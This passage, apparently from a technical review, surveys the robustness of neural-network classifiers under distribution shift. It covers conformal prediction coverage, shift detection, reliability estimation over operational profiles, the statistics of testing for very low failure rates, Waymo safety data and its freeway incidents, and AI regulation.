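The linear trend can also break down without an attacker. On Camelyon17, networks with 95% accuracy at the old hospitals had anywhere from about 50% accuracy, which is no better than guessing, to 95% at the new one. On CIFAR-10, the line explained only 44% of the variation under independent Gaussian pixel noise, the kind that most noise guarantees assume, but 93% when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the images. Developers therefore have to measure accuracy under independent noise, because they can't infer it from clean accuracy.

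### Averages that hide a reversal

Later work challenges what these upward lines suggested, that networks which do better on old data rarely do worse on new data. Both should happen when a network relies more heavily than others on a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the label in the old population but not in the new one. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a network that takes any animal on green grass for a cow because its training pictures of cows had grass in them.

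In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that it is common for networks with higher accuracy on the old data to have lower accuracy on parts of the new data. They trained up to 4,200 networks per dataset, recorded which new images each one classified correctly, and searched for a subset of images that showed this pattern. On chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation between old and new accuracy was 0.86 over all 71,433 images but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000, so the other 23% of images must have produced the upward trend. Networks that were better overall did worse on patients with certain pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs.

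A search for negative correlations will tend to find some, so it needs controls. Salaudeen and colleagues tested the chosen images on networks that weren't used in the search. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the most frequently misclassified images had a correlation near zero, so difficult images alone don't explain the reversal. Subsets with a correlation of −0.3 or lower made up about half of a set of online comments, but only 6% of a set of sketches. Finding such a subset requires labels for the new data, so a developer can't use this method to avoid the problem before deployment.

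In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) prove conditions under which a shift reliably tests whether a network depends on spurious correlations. Under those conditions, accuracy on the original data and accuracy on the shifted data should not have a strong positive correlation across models. They do on most popular benchmarks, so a good score there is weak evidence that a network has avoided shortcuts.

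### Networks trained on web-scale data

Large pretrained networks complicate the comparison because their training data may already include images like those in the shifted test set. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that large web image collections include blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures. High accuracy on ImageNet-C may therefore result from training on similar corruptions. Recent networks' scores on ImageNet-C have also levelled off.

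Li and colleagues created six stranger distortions, for example by rebuilding an image from small unrelated pictures of similar colour. They tested 58 vision networks, two general-purpose models from 2024 and 19 people. The new test separates networks well. Among nine networks pretrained on web images, accuracy had a standard deviation of about 27 points, compared with about 10 on other shifted test sets. The best networks matched or beat the best people. But the distortions are also synthetic, and the researchers tuned the strongest ones until people or a standard network could only guess, so the test doesn't show which network will do best at a new hospital.

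The effect of pretraining varied across the natural shifts that Miller and colleagues studied. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and then trained further on CIFAR-10 or FMoW were more accurate on both old and new data, but stayed on the same line as networks trained from scratch. On iWildCam, pretrained networks followed a different line. ImageNet networks that classified CIFAR-10 images without further training still lost accuracy on a re-collected test set, but less than the usual line predicts.

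### Coverage without a correction

Prediction sets can be tested more precisely because they come with a stated coverage. Kasa and Taylor (2023), in *Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures Under Distribution Shift*, set thresholds for 90% coverage on 25,000 ImageNet images and applied them unchanged to new data. They compared the fixed-threshold sets described in the previous section with adaptive sets, which add labels from most to least probable until their total probability reaches a threshold. The table gives coverage for ResNet-50 and a larger vision transformer. The row for Gaussian noise averages over the five strengths in ImageNet-C.

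| Test images | ResNet-50, fixed threshold | Transformer, fixed threshold | Transformer, adaptive sets | Labels per adaptive set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ImageNet | 89.9% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 4.6 |
| ImageNetV2 | 80.9% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 9.1 |
| Gaussian noise | 48.5% | 72.8% | 91.2% | 34.1 |
| ImageNet-R | 50.4% | 58.1% | 83.6% | 27.5 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.9% | 48.6% | 80.3% | 16.4 |

ResNet-50 fails on ImageNet-A by design, because the collectors kept only images that a ResNet-50 misclassified. The ImageNetV2 result is more worrying because that dataset's collectors tried to avoid a shift. With 10,000 images, the standard error of the accuracy is about 0.4 percentage points, so chance can't explain a nine-point drop.

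The loss of coverage also puts a lower bound on the radius a developer would have needed. Coverage can't fall by more than the total variation distance, so the distance between ImageNet and ImageNetV2 must be at least about 0.09. To guarantee 90% coverage over an ambiguity set of that radius, the threshold would have to give about 99% coverage on ImageNet. For ImageNet-R the distance is at least 0.3, so only prediction sets that list every label could guarantee 90% coverage.

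Adaptive sets kept their coverage better because they grew to include more labels. *Are foundation models for computer vision good conformal predictors?* (2024) found the same pattern in large pretrained networks, where adaptive sets included many more labels.

Coverage drops similarly on smaller datasets. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports coverage of 66.2% on CIFAR-10.1 and 63.9% on CIFAR-10.2, against a target of 80%. Both datasets are re-collected versions of the CIFAR-10 test set. Recalibrating with the network's own predictions as labels lowered coverage to 62.5% and 60.5%. Recalibrating on 1,000 correctly labelled new images gave 80.1% and 79.4%.

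On iWildCam, *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* found that coverage dropped by roughly 10% without correction. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) also found coverage well below target on this dataset, and reweighting with unlabelled photographs from the new camera positions restored it to the target on average.

Some natural shifts barely change coverage. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports changes of −0.7 points on online comments about different demographic groups and +0.4 points on product reviews from new users and time periods.

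### Stability as a sign of reliability

In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) tested whether a prediction deserves more trust if small random changes to the input don't alter it. They changed each image in six mild ways, including a two-degree rotation, slight noise and slight blur. Their consistency score combines how often the label stayed the same with how little the network's confidence changed. They compared this score with confidence alone, which is the probability the network gives to its chosen label on the unaltered image.

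The measure of success was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. On clean images, for convolutional networks with a newly trained final layer, AUROC was 0.819 using consistency and 0.876 using confidence. Confidence also had a higher average AUROC for transformers and for networks trained entirely on CIFAR-10. Checking consistency took 8 to 15 times as long as checking confidence.

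The reason lies in what it takes to change a label. Suppose the chosen label leads a rival by a margin $m$, and an alteration changes the network's scores by a vector $\Delta$. The rival can overtake only if the two scores together move by at least $m$, so

$$m\ \le\ |\Delta_{\text{chosen}}|+|\Delta_{\text{rival}}|\ \le\ \sqrt2\,\lVert\Delta\rVert_2.$$

The clean output already contains the margin, so consistency adds information only if wrong predictions move more than correct ones with the same margin. On clean images they hardly did, and the size of the movement identified errors with an AUROC of 0.515.

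Consistency was more useful on inputs that made the network's confidence misleading. On CIFAR-10 images with added noise, it beat the margin by 0.05 to 0.11. For attacks with perturbations of up to 2/255, it also separated attacked images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for confidence. An attacker who knew about the check could evade it, but then only 6% of attacks at 4/255 still changed the prediction.

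The benefit of adding consistency under noise didn't carry over to unfamiliar shifts. Kalita and Singh trained a score that combined confidence and consistency. Adding consistency raised the AUROC under noise by 0.13 when the score was trained on labelled examples of the same noise, but by 0.002 when it was trained on examples from every other family of corruption and none with noise.

The same inequality also gives a probabilistic guarantee. For each unlabelled calibration image, the program records the largest value of $\sqrt2\,\lVert\Delta\rVert_2$ over the six alterations, and uses a high quantile of these values as a threshold. A new image gets a certificate if its margin exceeds the threshold. At a 5% limit, the probability that an image gets a certificate and still changes label is at most 5%, averaged over images and calibration sets. In each of 84 runs, this happened to at most 0.3%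 of images. The method certified 23% of images on average, but fewer than 1% of corrupted CIFAR-10 images, so few certificates could fail there.

A stable prediction can still be wrong. On a set of retinal scans, one network kept its label under 91% of the alterations but was right on only 63% of scans. The training data contained few scans of drusen, small deposits under the retina, while the test set had equal numbers of each class. The network classified only 12% of the drusen scans correctly, and its wrong predictions on them were as stable as its other predictions.

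### How many populations a test covers

A test on real data can show that an assumption failed. If coverage is 81% on 10,000 new images instead of the guaranteed 90%, the old and new examples were not exchangeable. Good coverage on one shift is much weaker evidence about the next shift, because each population counts as a single observation, however many images it contains.

Suppose a developer wants to show that a network would reach its target accuracy at 90% or more of hospitals. If the test hospitals are a random sample of those that will use the network, the zero-failure rule from plain sampling requires 29 hospitals without a failure for 95% confidence. Salaudeen and colleagues hold out two Camelyon17 hospitals, with 276,560 images between them. If the network succeeded at both, that would show with the same confidence only that it succeeds at 22% or more of hospitals ($0.22^2\approx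 0.05$). More images from those two hospitals would measure accuracy there more precisely but wouldn't raise the 22%.

Data from even 29 hospitals can't show how a classifier will handle changes that later affect all of them, such as a new disease. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists new laws, dialects, software tools and prompt styles among the possible shifts for language models, and likens robustness to monitoring a changing system rather than certifying a fixed one.

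### Detecting a shift without labels

Once a network is in use, unlabelled inputs arrive long before anyone can check its answers. A simple way to detect a shift is to compare the network's average confidence on recent inputs with its average on old ones. Suppose confidence has a standard deviation of 0.2 and a shift lowers the average by 0.01. With 100 independent images, the standard error is 0.02, too large to detect the change reliably, but with 10,000 it falls to 0.002 and the change is obvious.

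Inputs in a batch must be independent, since a hundred frames of one street scene carry little more information than one frame. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) found that averaging uncertainty worked on batches of 10,000 corrupted CIFAR-10 images but failed for daily rankings of company shares. Each day's ranking covers few shares, their prices move together, and the link between inputs and outcomes can change because of factors missing from the inputs.

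In Kalita and Singh's tests, an alarm based on confidence had a balanced accuracy of 94% on corruptions not used to set it, compared with 72% for one based on consistency. The corruptions were synthetic, so the figures may not hold for natural shifts.

Other detectors test whether each input is unfamiliar, and how well they work depends on how the network was trained. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 ImageNet networks and found that detection improved as accuracy rose to about 76%, then declined slightly at higher accuracies. Most of the less accurate networks were adversarially trained, so training for adversarial robustness may make unfamiliar inputs harder to detect.

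A network can classify an unfamiliar input correctly. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) measured the correlation, across 50 networks, between accuracy and the share of radar images that a detector judged familiar. The correlation was significant on only one of four test sets, where it was at most 0.36.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Average thresholded confidence estimates accuracy directly. The developer uses labelled old data to choose a confidence level so that the share of inputs above it equals the network's accuracy. If accuracy is 90%, then 90% of the old inputs exceed this level. If only 80% of new inputs exceed it, the estimated accuracy on the new data is 80%. In Kalita and Singh's tests on corrupted images, the estimates were off by 4.9 percentage points on average, compared with 12.4 when consistency replaced confidence. The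 method assumes that the share of inputs above the level still matches accuracy after the shift. An attack that raises the network's confidence in wrong answers would break this assumption.

A second method compares several networks trained on the same task. If two of them disagree on 20% of new inputs, the estimated error rate is 20%. The theory behind this requires calibration, meaning that when 70% of such networks choose a label, it is right 70% of the time. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that calibration failed on ImageNet-R and on microscope images of cells, yet agreement still ranked networks almost correctly, with rank correlations of 0.926 and 0.979. Accurate ranking helps in choosing between networks but isn't enough for a guarantee, because a method could overestimate every network's accuracy by 20 points and still rank them perfectly.

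Lipton and colleagues showed that, under label shift, a classifier's predictions can be used to estimate the new label frequencies. Suppose a detector flags 90% of patients with pneumonia and 5% of the others. If it flags 9.25% of new patients, the share $q$ with pneumonia satisfies $0.9q+0.05(1-q)=0.0925$, so $q$ is 5%. This works only if scans of patients with and without pneumonia look the same as before. If a new scanner doubles the false alarms among healthy patients, the same equation gives an estimate of about 11%, even though the true share is still 5%.

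Kalita and Singh applied a related correction to the retinal scans. It reduced the gap between the networks' accuracy and their average consistency by about 40% when they used the true label frequencies, and by about 15% when they estimated the frequencies from unlabelled scans.

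## Evidence from systems in use and from safety assessment

Before approving a robot or a vehicle, a regulator needs to know how often it will fail in use. The failure rate depends on how often each kind of input occurs and how the system handles it. Software engineers use the term "operational profile" for the distribution of inputs that a system receives in use.

### Adding up failures over an operational profile

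Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, combine robustness estimates with an operational profile. They divide the input space into cells. If cell $i$ accounts for a share $w_i$ of the inputs in use, and the network mislabels a fraction $\lambda_i$ of the inputs in that cell, the probability that it mislabels the next input is

$$\lambda=\sum_i w_i\,\lambda_i.$$

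Suppose an underwater robot has to recognise pipelines, and its developers use three cells for the state of the water.

| Water | Failure probability | Share of images in summer | Share of images in winter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.01% | 90% | 60% |
| Cloudy | 0.5% | 9% | 30% |
| Very murky | 5% | 1% | 10% |
| Overall failure probability | | 0.10% | 0.66% |

The robot fails more than six times as often in winter, although its failure probability in each kind of water doesn't change. No mix of the three kinds of water can raise the overall failure probability above 5%, so developers who don't trust their weights can use the worst cell's failure probability instead. The 5% limit doesn't cover new kinds of image.

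The weights must also be estimated from data. If the 1% weight for very murky water comes from 2 images in a sample of 200, the true share could be as high as 3.1% at 95% confidence, which would double the summer failure probability.

The weights also show where improvement is most useful. Halving the failure probability in very murky water cuts summer failures by 24%, while halving it in clear water cuts them by 4%. *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (2021), from the same research group, argues that tests which ignore the operational profile are likely to waste effort on unrealistic or very rare adversarial examples.

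### Small cells and missing labels

In practice, the cells have to be small enough for every input in a cell to have the same correct label. Zhao and colleagues rely on an earlier finding that images with different labels are at least a distance $2r$ apart, where $r$ is typically three to seven times the perturbation size used in robustness research. Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate $r$ from the data and divide the input space into cells smaller than $r$.
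2. Estimate each cell's share of use by smoothing out the distribution of the collected inputs.
3. Estimate each cell's failure probability by random sampling. If the cell contains labelled data, use that label as the correct one. If it is empty, use the label that the network gives most often. If it contains conflicting labels, set the failure probability to 1.
4. Multiply each failure probability by its weight, add the results, and compute an upper limit from the variances.

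They first tried this on points in a square, which they divided into 62,500 cells. The estimated failure probability was 0.49%, but the network's error rate on test points was 1.8%. If the test points came from the same distribution as the collected data, the two figures should roughly agree.

The rule for empty cells probably explains much of the gap. If the network gives the same wrong label throughout an empty cell, the method treats that label as correct and records no failures. Two other artificial datasets fit this explanation. The estimate was 0.83% and the test error 8.0% with sparse data, compared with 0.52% and 0.79% with dense data.

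The reported upper limit at 97.5% confidence was also only slightly above 0.49%. Its calculation treats errors in the cells' weights as independent, so that they mostly cancel out. But the smoothing in step 2 spread each data point over a distance about 50 times the width of a cell, so neighbouring weights tend to be too high or too low together.

### From points in a square to images

Images have too many possible cells to evaluate them all. Splitting each pixel's range in two would already give about $10^{236}$ cells for a 784-pixel MNIST digit. Zhao and colleagues therefore used a network that compresses each image to 8 numbers for MNIST or 16 for CIFAR-10, and evaluated only the most common cells in this smaller space. The estimated failure probability was 3.7% on MNIST and 23.4% on CIFAR-10, compared with test errors of 2.4% and 8.5%. Weighting all cells equally, instead of by the operational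 profile, would have raised the MNIST estimate to 10.7%. At the reported speeds, the evaluations took about 20 hours for MNIST and 43 hours for CIFAR-10.

Leaving out rare cells limits how low a failure probability the method can establish. If the evaluated cells cover 99% of use and the developer cautiously assumes that the network always fails in the rest, the upper limit on that probability can't be below 1%.

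In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) estimate the failure probability around each image in a random sample from the dataset, then weight the results by how common such images are. This may count frequency twice, because if the dataset already represents actual use, common images appear in the sample more often even without weights. For example, if two equally large regions account for 90% and 10% of use, the first would get about 99% of the total weight instead of 90%.

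### Two robots

Dong and colleagues applied the method to a simulated underwater vehicle that docks and inspects equipment autonomously. Its network had to recognise six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and the docking cage. Adversarial training lowered the estimated failure probability, as it had on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

A second study used a real wheeled robot that recognises five kinds of traffic sign. Adversarial training reduced the average precision of the robot's network, a standard measure of detection accuracy, from 0.98 to about 0.81. Dong and colleagues warn that a loss this large can make a network less reliable overall, even if it becomes more robust. Neither study compared the estimated failure probability with a failure rate measured in long-term use.

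They call the method's independence assumption hard to justify in practice, and its labelling of empty cells a strong assumption if the network does very badly in some regions. They also acknowledge that the collected data may not represent actual use, because developers often gather similar numbers of images for each class. The method assumes that inputs are spread evenly within a cell, but they accept that real variation, such as changes in lighting, may follow another pattern. They doubt that any equally rigorous method has weaker assumptions.

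### From a classifier to a system

A misclassification causes harm only through its effect on the rest of the system. Dong and colleagues trace the consequences with a fault tree, a diagram that shows which combinations of component failures lead to an accident. In the underwater vehicle, misclassifying an object can lead the vehicle to plan a bad path and then fail to keep a safe distance. Engineers can also work backward through the tree to find how reliable the classifier must be for the whole vehicle to meet its target.

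The result depends heavily on whether components fail independently. Suppose a robot has two networks, each of which fails on 0.1% of inputs, and an accident requires both to fail. If the failures are independent, both networks fail on one input in a million. If all the failures fall on the same 1% of difficult inputs, each network fails on a tenth of those. Both then fail on one input in 10,000, assuming their failures are independent within that 1%.

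Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA argue in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that experiments can't establish that backup programs written by separate teams fail independently at the very low failure rates life-critical systems require.

### The testing time for very low failure rates

Butler and Finelli also convert a failure probability per input into one per hour. If a program processes $K$ inputs an hour and fails on each with a constant probability $p$, the probability of at least one failure in $t$ hours is

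$$1-(1-p)^{Kt}\ \approx\ 1-e^{-Ktp}.$$

A classifier that processes ten inputs a second and fails on each with probability $p=10^{-6}$ has a 3.5% chance of at least one failure in an hour, if failures are independent. For a camera, this can overstate how often incidents begin, because errors tend to occur in consecutive frames. If each difficult scene causes 100 wrong frames in a row, there are far fewer incidents, but each lasts ten seconds.

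Aircraft control and similar systems have targets such as a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ over a ten-hour mission. At ten inputs a second, the failure probability per input, $p$, can be no higher than $2.8\times10^{-15}$. A system that just meets this target runs for an average of $10^{10}$ hours, or 1.1 million years, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once shortens the average wait to 114 years. Showing at 95% confidence that a system meets the target takes about three times as long without a failure, by the zero-failure rule.

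Butler and Finelli argue that running tests faster than real time is of limited help because someone must also determine whether each answer is correct. For a neural network, a simulator can supply both the images and the correct labels, and many processors can share the work. The results are then valid only to the extent that the simulator matches real use.

In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analyse, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed bugs. Extrapolating this trend suggests that the program would meet the aircraft target after programmers removed 23 bugs, but that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Such extrapolation is even less certain for a neural network, because retraining to correct one error can change its answers to any other input. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes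 that the reliability levels one can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

### Counting miles

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. People in the United States had about 77 reported injuries and 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that a driverless fleet would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher. Under the zero-failure rule, the fleet would need only about 4 million miles without a reported injury to show the same for its injury rate.

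Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20% takes about 8.8 billion miles of driving. RAND calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 400 years. A participant in the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* objected that 100,000 cars driving one hour a day could cover the distance in 14 years. The reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini points out, in a message quoted by Jones (2025), that these calculations assume that the cars and the way people use them stay the same.

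### What driverless taxis have shown

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Its cars were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. They were involved in about 3 crashes that caused serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the expected 58. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to compare deaths alone. At the national rate, human drivers would cause only about three deaths over that distance.

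An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), supports the main result. It analysed about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024 and found 81% fewer injury crashes than with human drivers, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. Waymo supplied the mileage figures, because US rules require companies to report crashes but not miles.

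Waymo's comparison uses a kind of operational profile. Its cars often drive in busy districts where people crash more, so Waymo weights the human crash rate in each area by the miles its own cars drive there. The data didn't allow a similar adjustment for time of day, and the cities get little snow. Waymo also raises the human injury figure to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

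The average covers considerable variation:

| Injury crashes | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, per million miles | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Phoenix, per million miles | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| Los Angeles, per million miles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Between vehicles at intersections, all cities | 15 | 404 | 96% |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind, all cities | 88 | 169 | 48% |

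The last two rows show crash counts over the whole distance, with the human figure scaled to the same mileage. Waymo counts every crash regardless of fault, so the rear-end figure includes crashes where another driver hit a Waymo car.

These figures describe a whole system with several kinds of sensor, planning software and remote staff who can advise a car in difficulty. They don't measure how often its classifiers make mistakes. The system may have corrected many misclassifications before they mattered, and some crashes may have happened even though every object was classified correctly.

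### Construction zones on freeways

Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, because its cars had driven too few freeway miles. The company began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. By November 2026 it allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

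On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway near San Francisco. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). The company said the incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

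The average crash rate can be low even when the hazard is real. For example, a car might meet a construction closure once in 100,000 miles and wrongly enter one in ten of them. If one in a hundred wrong entries injured someone, Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles would rise by only 0.01, even though any wrong entry could kill a road worker.

Even a very large fleet has little experience of rare situations. A situation that arises once every 10 million miles would have come up about 27 times in 271 million miles. If the cars had handled it correctly every time, the 95% upper confidence bound on their failure probability in that situation would still be 10.5%. The 27 cases may also not be independent, because the cars run similar software.

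Corrective measures don't show that a known problem has been solved. After similar incidents in May 2026 led to an earlier pause and corrective measures, Waymo gradually resumed freeway rides from late July. The state agency said that the cars continued to enter construction zones despite the changes. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that constant changes to the software and vehicles also make it hard to draw firm conclusions from past miles. Waymo pools results from many software versions because separating them would leave too few crashes in each group. It uses a separate assessment to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release.

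### Rules and standards

The main European rules and standards require evidence of robustness but don't set a general maximum failure probability for neural networks. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout their lifetime. Providers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use, make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and take suitable measures against adversarial examples. These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for high-risk uses such as recruitment, and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

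The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers how to assess the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 (2021) gives an overview of statistical, formal and empirical methods. Part 2 (2023) explains how to use formal methods, which include the verifiers described earlier. Developers still have to decide which perturbations matter and how much robustness is enough.

In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks applicants to define the conditions in which a system will operate and to show that their data represent those conditions. Applicants also have to bound the generalization gap and test the trained model's robustness.

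IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, sets numerical targets. At its strictest level, a system that operates continuously may have at most one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. Demonstrating this through testing alone would take about 34,000 years under the zero-failure rule. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the standard highly recommends probabilistic testing at this level but also states that such high reliability is difficult to demonstrate that way.

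Where no numerical target exists, regulators can compare a new system with what it replaces. Dong and colleagues cite French railway law, which requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. They suggest comparing the underwater vehicle with human divers or remote operators, but found little data on how often either fails. For driverless cars, Reimer considers human drivers a reasonable starting point but thinks a larger service has to be "magnitudes safer". Showing that driverless cars have one-tenth the death rate of human drivers would take at least 2.75 billion miles of driving, about ten times as far as Waymo's cars had driven by June 2026.
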